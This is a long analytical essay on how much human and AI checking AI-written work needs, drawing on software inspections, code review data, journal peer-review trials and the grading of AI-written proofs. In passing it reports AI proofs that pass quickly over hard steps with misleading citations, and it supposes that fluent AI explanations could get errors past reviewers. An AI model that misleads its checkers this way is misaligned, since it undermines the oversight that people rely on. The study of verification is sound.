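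These results assume that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new ones, and that the checker knows the AI's error rate, although estimating a low rate takes many checked drafts. They also assume that the checker decides the length of the check in advance and continues to the end even after finding the error. Lijo calculates that if checkers instead stop at the first error, better AI makes the final work very slightly worse, with errors escaping in 0.60 percent of drafts when the AI's error rate is 30 percent and in 0.84 percent when it is 2 percent.

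The assumption of an exponential curve matters more. When Lijo tried curves on which the chance of finding an error rises or falls during the check, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. But overconfidence in the AI never led to a longer check or fewer escaped errors under any curve tested. Another weakness is that c is hard to estimate, because few organisations know what an escaped error costs them.

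### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, again reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each. Some briefs had one planted mistake, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed mistake as 600 minutes.

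Lijo first measured the detection curve by limiting the number of lookups, using 25 flawed drafts at each limit. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Koopman's law fitted these results better than a straight line, but not very closely. With the best-fitting κ of 3.1 lookups, it predicts 28, 62 and 95 percent.

Next, the reviewer chose how much to check after Lijo had told it the drafts' true error rate. It checked more, on average, when the rate was higher. The increase is gradual in the formula, but 96 percent of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. The reviewer switched from none to all nine between error rates of 2 and 5 percent, close to the 4.5 percent at which a full 27-minute check becomes worthwhile. Since a full check caught everything, no errors escaped at error rates of 10 percent or more. The prediction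 that better AI leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged is therefore still untested.

In the last part, 30 percent of the drafts had an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3 percent did. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 9 of 40 drafts (22.5 percent). When Lijo told it the true error rate for the same drafts, it let none through. Because of the false error rate, the reviewer skipped checking altogether in 29 of the 40 reviews. By the time values in the prompt, this saved an average of 21 minutes per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through.

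Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Skipping checks also followed its instructions, because at the stated error rate of 3 percent, leaving a draft unchecked would lose an expected 18 minutes, less than a full check would take. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

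This is good evidence that a wrong error rate can ruin an otherwise competent automated check. It is much weaker evidence about people, who don't usually receive a price list and may get bored after a hundred drafts without errors. The exercise was also unusually easy, because each error was on one of nine lines and was obvious to anyone who looked there.

### Software inspections

Human data go back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) measured their "error detection efficiency", the share of the errors already in a product that an inspection finds. A team usually had four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each studied the material alone. The team then met and worked through every piece of logic, only to find errors and not to discuss how to fix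 them.

For operating systems and similar software, Fagan suggests preparing at 125 lines of code an hour and inspecting at 150. At those rates, a team of four needs about 59 person-hours to prepare for and inspect a thousand lines.

At Aetna, an insurance company, inspections of a business program with 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections found 82 percent of the known errors. In one systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both shares are probably too high, since the totals leave out errors that nobody noticed.

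Aetna's teams worked four to six times as fast as the systems programmers and still found a larger share of the errors. The business program was probably easier to understand, which would make κ smaller, so this result doesn't show that speed is harmless. A rate in lines per hour that is safe for one kind of code may be far too fast for another.

Fagan also noticed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours, but recovered after doing something else for a while. He recommended sessions of no more than two hours, and at most two a day. Because of this fatigue, which Koopman's law leaves out, eight hours of checking in one sitting would find less than four two-hour sessions. Checkers who have stopped finding errors by late afternoon may find more the next morning.

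People find fewer errors when they check their own work alone. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) analysed records from a training course in which developers reviewed their own designs before going further. They caught 53 percent of the defects they had introduced in those designs.

### Review speed at Cisco

Much of the popular advice on how fast to review code comes from a study at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to the company's teleconferencing software, in 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which sold the reviewing tool, analysed the data and published a summary in CM Crossroads. Smart Bear advises reviewers to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suspects that anyone going faster than 1,000, which allows 3.6 seconds a line, isn't really looking at the code.

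The tool's log of defects was unreliable, so the analysts read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Conley reports in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. Those who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more than average, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87 percent of cases.

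This is what a detection curve would predict, but the study didn't assign reviewers to different speeds. Finding a defect also slows a review down, because the reviewer has to explain it and may have to argue about it, so some of the relationship could exist because defects make reviews longer. Smart Bear's limit of about an hour per review has similar problems. In its summary, Smart Bear derives that limit from two others, at most 400 lines and at most 400 lines an hour, though it adds that many other studies agree.

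The study also counted only the defects that reviewers found. In 61 percent of the sampled reviews they found none, either because the code had no defects or because they missed them. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says reviewers who keep to the Cisco limits will get a "70-90% yield". The Cisco data can't support that figure without a count of the defects reviewers missed.

The same problem affects a finding about explanations. In about 15 percent of reviews, authors had added comments to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. Smart Bear read a sample of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the comments. Conley suspects that the comments made reviewers less critical. If Conley is right, an AI that explains its code well could get more errors past its reviewers, and the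 low defect count would wrongly suggest that the code was good.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. Three quarters had no effect on the software's visible behavior, and fixing them mainly made the code easier to understand and change. A longer review that finds ten more defects may therefore find only two or three that would hurt a user.

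Adding reviewers should work like adding time, as long as they don't all miss the same defects. If two people find half the defects, four should find three quarters, provided that each person's misses are independent of the others'. Porter and colleagues tested team size in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, which covered 88 inspections by 11 experienced developers. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither more reviewers nor a second team made a significant difference to the share of defects found. An experiment of this size could miss a moderate improvement, but the result is hard to reconcile with reviewers missing defects independently.

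### Planted errors in journal papers

Medical journals have tested reviewers on papers with a known number of planted errors. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report mentioned an average of two of the eight. The experiment tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition made a difference.

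*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three published papers about medical trials. All reviewers assessed the first paper. Some then attended a one-day workshop, some received a training package to use at home, and a control group got no training. Everyone received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

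On the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, or 24 percent. Reviewers with the home package found 3.14, and those who attended the workshop found 2.96. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) went back to the data to see which errors reviewers had missed. Across the three papers, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to about 3 of the nine major errors (about 29 to 33 percent), according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review.

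Reviewers in the trial spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. The difference is not significant, so trained reviewers found over 40 percent more errors on the second paper in about the same time. Knowing what to look for had increased the number of errors found in a check of any given length, at least for a few months. Skill also makes a large difference among untrained reviewers. Callaham found that a journal's highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as its poorly rated ones.

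These counts understate what reviewers could have found. A reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in one of the *BMJ* experiments wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. He had no reason to look for more flaws, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

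Finding a few of the errors may be enough to decide whether to accept or reject a paper. In the control group, 76 percent of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, though they had found only a quarter of its major errors. But that paper had nine major errors. If a reviewer has an independent 24 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 92 percent. For a paper with only one major error, it is 24 percent. An AI draft that is sound except for one serious mistake is more like the paper with one error, which is also the case Lijo's model describes.

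Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, but reviewers also miss many real errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### Whether detection levels off

None of these studies can show directly whether the share of errors found levels off below 100 percent. That would require planting a known number of errors and recording how many the same people had found after one, two and ten hours. The journal trials give only one average time and one average share of errors found.

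Two very different curves fit those averages. If Koopman's law holds and reviewers find 24 percent of major errors in 109 minutes, κ is about 6.6 hours, and finding 90 percent would take about 15 hours. The reviewers may instead have found nearly everything they would ever find in the first 109 minutes. An editor should ask for more hours of review in the first case and for a different reviewer in the second.

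A curve can also look as if it has levelled off when it has only slowed down, because some errors are easier to find than others. This was true even in Lijo's simple briefs. Over checks of one to nine lookups, the AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44 to 67 percent of each of the other kinds of error. If half of all errors take an average of 5 minutes to find and the other half take an average of 50, a checker would find 60 percent of them in 15 minutes and 72 percent in half an hour. The curve would seem to be levelling off, but the checker would find 95 percent in two hours.

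*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, a search theory paper, proves that the chance of detecting a stationary target under the best search plan approaches 100 percent as search time grows without limit. A checker who can't recognise an error has no such guarantee. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68 percent of reviewers didn't realise that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Most of them had presumably read both. Some may have been careless, but others would probably have missed the problem on a second reading too, as follows from Wentworth's argument.

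If detection does level off, Lijo's conclusion about better AI changes. Let a be the largest share of errors that a checker would ever find, so that s(V) = a(1 − e^(−V/κ)). The same calculation as before gives an escaped-error rate of

q† + (1 − a) × q

as long as the draft is worth checking at all. With Lijo's other numbers and a ceiling of 80 percent, errors escape in 2.85 percent of drafts when the AI's error rate is 10 percent, and in 1.85 percent when it is 5 percent. A better AI now improves the finished work as well as shortening the check. No amount of extra time from the same checker can remove the second term, because it consists of errors that the checker would look at and accept.

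## What code review records show about the spread of checking time

The experiments on inspections and journal papers report average times, which don't show how often a check takes ten or twenty times as long as usual. Code review leaves time-stamped records of millions of checks, so researchers can plot the whole distribution. But the timestamps only mark when somebody acted, and much of the time between them may not have been spent checking.

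### What the stamps record

In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured three periods that all start when an author publishes a change. The first ends when another person comments on the change, accepts it or rejects it. The second ends when another person accepts it, and the third when it enters the code base. The data cover 350,043 reviews from open-source projects that use Gerrit or Phabricator, two code review tools.

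The median time to a first response was 4 hours on Gerrit and 5 on Phabricator. The median time to acceptance was 42 hours on Gerrit and 16 on Phabricator, but the median times to merge were almost the same, at 49 and 52 hours. By default, Gerrit starts merging a change as soon as a reviewer accepts it, while on Phabricator a person has to start the merge. A researcher who had only the merge times would conclude that reviewers on the two tools were about equally fast.

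The medians of successive stages don't add up to the median of the total, but the means do. These are the mean hours per stage for five of the projects, calculated from the published averages:

| Project (tool) | Before first response | First response to acceptance | Acceptance to merge | Mean total | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStack (Gerrit) | 52 | 240 | 16 | 307 | 62 |
| LibreOffice (Gerrit) | 60 | 35 | 2 | 98 | 21 |
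| Mozilla (Phabricator) | 43 | 40 | 107 | 191 | 46 |
| LLVM (Phabricator) | 84 | 171 | 122 | 378 | 70 |
| FreeBSD (Phabricator) | 102 | 124 | 310 | 536 | 58 |

At Mozilla, only 40 of the 191 hours fell between the first response and acceptance. Those 40 hours include the time authors spent rewriting and leave out the reading that reviewers did before first responding. Much of the time after acceptance is waiting. In 42 to 59 percent of reviews, depending on the Phabricator project, nobody did anything between acceptance and merge, and reviewers asked for further changes in only 1 to 4 percent.

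The mean total is 4 to 9 times the median in every row, so a few very slow changes account for most of the hours. The totals also leave out many checks, because Kudrjavets and colleagues removed changes that reviewers rejected or never accepted, as well as changes that authors accepted themselves (about 18 percent of the Gerrit reviews). Most studies of AI-written code get their data from GitHub, where projects usually don't record when a change was accepted. Only 4 of 100 randomly chosen GitHub projects used the approval feature, and they used it inconsistently.

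### Active reviewing time at Google

Some companies, including Meta, have better data because they log what reviewers do in the review tool. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Smart Bear's tool has recorded how long reviewers look at a change since 2006, partly to identify those who looked too briefly for its size. The time a page is open may include time when nobody is reading it, but it is closer to active checking time than the time between publication and merging.

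Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, estimated active reviewing time at Google from logged actions such as opening a change, viewing the code and writing a comment. They grouped a reviewer's actions on the same change into one session if no more than 10 minutes passed between one action and the next. A nine-minute phone call in the middle of a review would count as reviewing, while fifteen minutes of reading without a logged action would split the session and not be counted. Over five weeks in late 2016, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6.

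Other estimates are higher, though the methods differ. Open-source developers have reported 6.4 hours a week. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives 5.2 to 10 hours for three projects at a German software company, based on interviews and on how long issues stayed in the review state. Time in that state includes waiting, which may partly explain the high figure.

Google's turnaround times come from about 9 million changes its developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and took less than 4 hours from the review request to the end of the process. Median times to approval were 17.5 hours at AMD and 14.7 to 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects. Over 80 percent of Google's changes needed at most one round of revisions, and fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. Google's process is therefore unusually light,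 which makes its figures a favourable baseline.

The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week. Dividing the median reviewing time of 2.6 hours a week by 4 gives about 39 minutes of active time per change. This estimate is rough because the two medians come from different periods and may not describe the same developer, and the hours include time spent by people who looked at a change without approving it. Still, it suggests that an ordinary review takes tens of minutes of work.

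If 25,000 developers each review code for 3.2 hours a week, they spend a total of 80,000 hours a week, equal to the work of 2,000 people on a 40-hour week. That fits a later Google paper, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), which states that reviews take thousands of developer-years per year, although that total also includes the time developers spend getting their own changes through review.

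Reviewers spend only part of this time deciding whether the code is good enough. Google introduced code review mainly so that developers would write code that others could understand, and reviewers also use it to teach. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, only 2 said the reviewer's comments had found a bug. Dividing total review hours by the number of changes therefore overstates the time spent on verification, but a thorough verification would not necessarily take less time.

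### What predicts the length of a review

Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, collected findings that reviews take less time when the author knows the project, the reviewer is experienced, the queue is short, the change is small and the files have had few defects. An author who knows the project may write code that is easier to check, but may also know whom to ask. A short queue mostly reduces waiting time.

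Developers are often advised to keep code changes small. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) tested this advice on 826,259 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. The rank correlation between a pull request's size and its time to merge was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that larger pull requests always took longer and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlation was weak in all ten programming languages, ranging from 0.20 to 0.37.

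Checking 500 lines may still take longer than checking 5. Suppose one change takes 5 minutes to read and another takes 50, and each waits between 1 and 100 hours. The 45-minute difference in checking time would hardly show in the time to merge. Reviewers may also read large changes less carefully. On Gerrit and Phabricator, the share of changes that reviewers accepted at the first response fell as changes grew, but rose again above about 180 lines. Kudrjavets and colleagues suspect that reviewers skim changes beyond a certain size.

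Size better predicts how much people discuss a change. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* measured effort by counting reviews and comments on 33,707 AI-written pull requests, and found that effort had a correlation of about 0.6 with size. A model used details available when a pull request opened, such as its size and the types of files it changed, to predict which pull requests would be in the most-discussed fifth. The 20 percent with the highest predicted effort included 69 percent of that most-discussed fifth.

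A project could use such a model to send difficult changes to its best reviewers. However, size alone was a much weaker predictor in projects that weren't in the training data. Its score for ranking difficult changes above easy ones fell from 0.93 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while the full model scored 0.83. The measure of effort is also incomplete, since a reviewer who spends three hours testing a change and then approves it with one comment would appear to have done very little.

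### A day for half, two weeks for a tenth

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running large language models, and developers on both projects use AI coding tools heavily. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, collected their merged pull requests up to June 2026. These are the times from opening to merging since January 2025:

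| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.04 days | 0.62 days |
| 90th percentile | 16.8 days | 14.3 days |
| 90th percentile divided by median | 16 | 23 |

Half of vLLM's merged pull requests took about a day or less, but one in ten took more than 16.8 days. Spreads this wide existed before coding agents began opening pull requests. In Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi's earlier study of 100 GitHub projects, the median was 18 hours and the 90th percentile was 318 hours, about 18 times as long.

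Waiting could account for nearly all of the time that the slowest tenth of pull requests stay open. A pull request that takes 16.8 days is open for 403 hours. Two full eight-hour days of review would be 4 percent of that, and 39 minutes, the rough Google figure, would be less than 0.2 percent. The rest would include nights and weekends, the author's rewriting, automated tests and the reviewer's other work.

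The records therefore fit two very different distributions of active checking time. Every check might take about 40 minutes, with all the variation coming from waiting, in which case more reviewers would shorten the delays. Or the slow pull requests might also take far more work, as Li, Ye and Olowoniyi suggest in describing a possible mix of routine changes and ones that affect the whole system's design. The project would then need reviewers who understand that design, and hiring others might help very little.

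There is some evidence that the queue is growing. vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and 797 a month from 2025, while the median number of lines added hardly changed, from 18 to 19. Over the latest period, the number merged each month fell from 69 to 54 percent of the number opened. This ratio isn't an acceptance rate, because people may open a pull request in one month and merge it in another. The timings leave out pull requests that never merged or hadn't merged by June. If many of them were slow, the 90th percentile for reaching any verdict is longer than 16.8 days.

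### AI-written pull requests

Studies that compare AI-written with human-written pull requests seem to conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects merged the AI-written ones several times faster and discussed them less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also found a longer final stage for AI-written changes.

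The split in *Early-Stage Prediction* helps explain how both can be true. Projects merged 28.3 percent of pull requests instantly, within a minute of opening. The rest took longer, and projects accepted 68.7 percent of them. Among rejected pull requests with human feedback, AI agents abandoned 3.8 percent, meaning the agents made no further changes for more than 14 days after the feedback. This small share leaves out pull requests that nobody has formally closed.

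Instant merges changed a median of 68 lines. Reading that many in a minute leaves less than 0.9 seconds a line, and Smart Bear doubts that people who spend under 3.6 seconds a line are really reading. Either someone checked the code before opening the pull request, or nobody checked it before the merge, and GitHub's timestamps don't show which.

Roughly 98 percent of the instant merges also came from one system, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about two thirds of the pull requests in the sample. People merged 42.9 percent of Codex's pull requests within a minute, compared with 2.9 percent for Claude, 1.0 percent for Devin and 0.1 percent for GitHub Copilot. The headline figure may therefore describe how people used Codex in 2025 better than it describes AI-written code in general.

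The different results can come from the same data. Suppose a project receives 100 human-written changes and 100 AI-written ones. Each human-written change gets one round of review and merges after 20 hours. Developers merge 60 of the AI-written changes immediately without review, and the other 40 take two rounds and 30 hours. The median AI-written change merges almost instantly, but a researcher who looks only at review conversations finds twice as many rounds for AI-written code. Both findings are correct, but neither measures how long it takes to check a typical AI-written change.

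A study's result also depends on which tasks and agents it includes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 AI-written pull requests in popular Python projects and found that developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-defined work, which may be quick to check whoever writes it. Projects merged 90 percent of the pull requests from Codex but only 38 percent of those from Devin. Between equal numbers of merged AI-written and human-written changes, most differences were small, and the AI-written changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

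### Changes with no human review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. Another 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents, leaving 16 percent with any visible human involvement. This looks like a collapse of human checking, but the comparison with human-written changes depends on the definitions:

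| Share with no human review | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, same projects | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| *3100 Opinions*, merged changes in mid-2025 | over 50% | about 14% |
| *3100 Opinions*, merged changes in early 2026 | close to 14% | about 14% |

The two studies' results for human-written code are further apart than the results for human-written and AI-written code within either study. One reason is that Duma and colleagues count a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read the code and approved it without commenting. They also include pull requests that were never merged.

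*3100 Opinions* reports that the developer who asked an agent for the code was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of AI-written changes. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are reasonable, since the developer didn't write the code but did decide what it should do.

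A difference can also disappear when researchers average the data differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research and development, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. The number of review comments per thousand lines also fell for both kinds of change, and the rate for human-written code moved towards the rate for AI-written code, so human-written code may no longer be a stable baseline.

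Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less checking. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues ranked eight reviewing activities by how much time each took. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up the ranking by an average of about one place, and writing feedback moved down by 0.8 places. If people do review this way, AI-written code shifts their time from an activity that leaves a public record to one that usually doesn't. The ranking shows only relative amounts, so we can't tell from it whether total reviewing time rose.

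Duma and colleagues classified 26 percent of human comments on AI-written changes as instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6 percent for human-written changes in the same projects. These comments don't evaluate the code, so a study that counts every comment as review would include repair work in its measure of checking time.

### When software takes the easy checks

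Companies are also changing which code people review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year and that the average change a person merged roughly doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that estimates the risk of each change, reviews the low-risk ones automatically and sends the others to people. It has merged more than 331,000 changes.

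The median review took 35 percent less elapsed time with RADAR than with human reviewers. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes. These results are encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that it predicts are safe, so they don't show that it checks code of the same risk as well as a person would.

Automating easy reviews can make the remaining human reviews look slower even if nothing about them has changed. If software handled the five shortest checks in the hypothetical queue B, the median human review time would double from 30 minutes to 60. Total human review time would fall by only 12 percent, from 830 minutes to 730. A company that saw only the higher median might wrongly conclude that AI had made code harder to check.

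### From review records to verification cost

Review records set an upper limit on how long people spent checking, because a reviewer can't have worked on a change for longer than it was open unless they saw it beforehand. At Google, the faster half of changes were each reviewed within 4 hours of the request, so no reviewer spent longer than that on one during the review. But reviewers may have needed more time than they spent.

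Merge records don't measure that reliability, because a project may merge a change with a serious bug or reject a correct one it doesn't want. Maintainers' approval is also an uncertain guide. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. A project that approves everything after a glance would have short review times and few comments, just like a project whose code is easy to check.

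Companies that log active time could measure the spread of checking time much more accurately. Sadowski and colleagues published hours per developer per week, which can't show how checking time varies between changes. The same kind of log could give the active minutes each reviewer spent on each change, including in reviews that people abandoned. To estimate reliability, a company could have experts recheck a random sample of approved and rejected changes, including some that merged within a minute, and count the errors the first reviewers missed.

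## How long referees take, and what machine-checked proofs change

Journals, like code review tools, record when a submission arrived and when someone decided on it, but seldom how long anyone spent reading it. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent about two hours on each paper, and Leike's estimate for NeurIPS is about three hours per reviewer. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. Forty hours of work on a proof would fill less than 1 percent of that half-year, so most of the turnaround time is probably waiting.

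A long wait doesn't guarantee a thorough check either. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reviews how mathematicians have decided since the 1500s that proofs are correct. Fukui cites interviews with editors of leading journals, who first judge a paper's importance from quick opinions. The check for correctness comes later, is slow, and never guarantees that the paper is correct. One mathematician Fukui cites thought most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed.

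Some mathematical papers contain serious errors. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) summarises a study in which researchers had an AI model look for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 preprints, which can appear online without being refereed. The model reported major errors in about 6 percent. It probably missed others, because a true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample.

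Among 137 preprints from August and September 2026, the rate was 1.5 percent, or 2 papers. The earlier rate would have given about 8. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that errors in AI-written arguments may also be harder for a model to detect.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer calculations. A panel of referees reviewed it for the *Annals of Mathematics* for years, but they couldn't check all the computations and were only "99% certain" that the proof was correct. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

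The 99 percent figure was the referees' confidence, not a measured rate of correct verdicts. More years of reading would probably not have made them certain, because nobody can check three gigabytes of calculations by hand.

In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a formal language so that a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step, could verify it. Flyspeck took 11 years, until August 2014, compared with about seven for the refereeing. But it settled whether the proof was correct, which the referees had been unable to do.

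Some proofs are too long for any referee to check, even without computation. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians. They announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case stayed open until 2004, when two of them proved it in more than 1,200 pages. Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof.

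### Grading AI-written proofs

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. It began in February 2026 with ten problems. The organisers found that AI models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Companies and amateurs also had a week to try the problems, with no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of these solutions nearly impossible to check.

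The people who ran the models were also unsure which attempts were correct. On 14 February, OpenAI considered six of its ten attempts likely to be correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at "at least five", because OpenAI had concluded from other mathematicians' comments that its attempt at problem 2 was wrong.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers paid experts to do the grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems, which produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to do refereeing that normally takes half a year or more. Each solution had two or three referees, who didn't know which system had written it. Based on their reports, editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions, which counted as a pass.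 Another 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix the error without them reviewing the correction. Whether a solution passed therefore depended partly on how much more checking it needed.

Thirty people working two eight-hour days at the meeting is 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 solutions. With two or three referees per solution, each referee spent about four to six hours on a solution. This rough estimate includes breaks and discussion but leaves out any work before or after the meeting.

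The mathematicians who set the problems also described how long they had taken to solve them:

| Problem | Time to solve it | AI solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | a third of their working time for two weeks | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | 4 to 5 months, by two people | 2 of 3 |

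If a referee spent the average time on problem 7, checking a solution took longer than finding one. For problem 5, if the weeks were full-time, a referee's four to six hours are 2 to 4 percent of the solving time. These figures fit Leike's view that checking takes less effort relative to doing the work as the work gets longer. But the organisers chose only problems with human solutions of at most eight pages, which favours problems where a long search ends in a short answer. The referees also probably spent less than the average time on problem 7 and more on others.

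When the referees disagreed, they were mostly choosing between neighbouring grades. One referee asked for minor revisions to a solution to problem 1, and another found it essentially flawless. Referees debated whether to reject a solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, and a referee of problem 10 placed a solution between those two grades. None of these disagreements crossed the line between passing and failing. But the referees were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

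The AI systems' writing added to the referees' work. The systems often explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claim. One solution to problem 5 treated a result that holds only "almost everywhere" (with exceptions of zero probability) as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. The disputed solution to problem 8 supported its main claim with two citations, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it.

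Correct solutions could also be slow to check. One referee called a solution to problem 6 essentially flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. The best system solved nine, compared with six or seven in June. OpenAI's model on its own solved seven, and its attempts at all ten problems cost $36, down from $117 for the June model. Grading again took thirty experts two days, or roughly ten hours per solution. The price of attempting the problems fell by more than two thirds, while the expert time per solution fell by about a fifth at most.

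First Proof also began deducting points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they couldn't solve. Each wrong proof that a system withholds saves those ten hours. This is one of the few ways a better AI system directly reduces the work of checking, though only if it can detect its own errors.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

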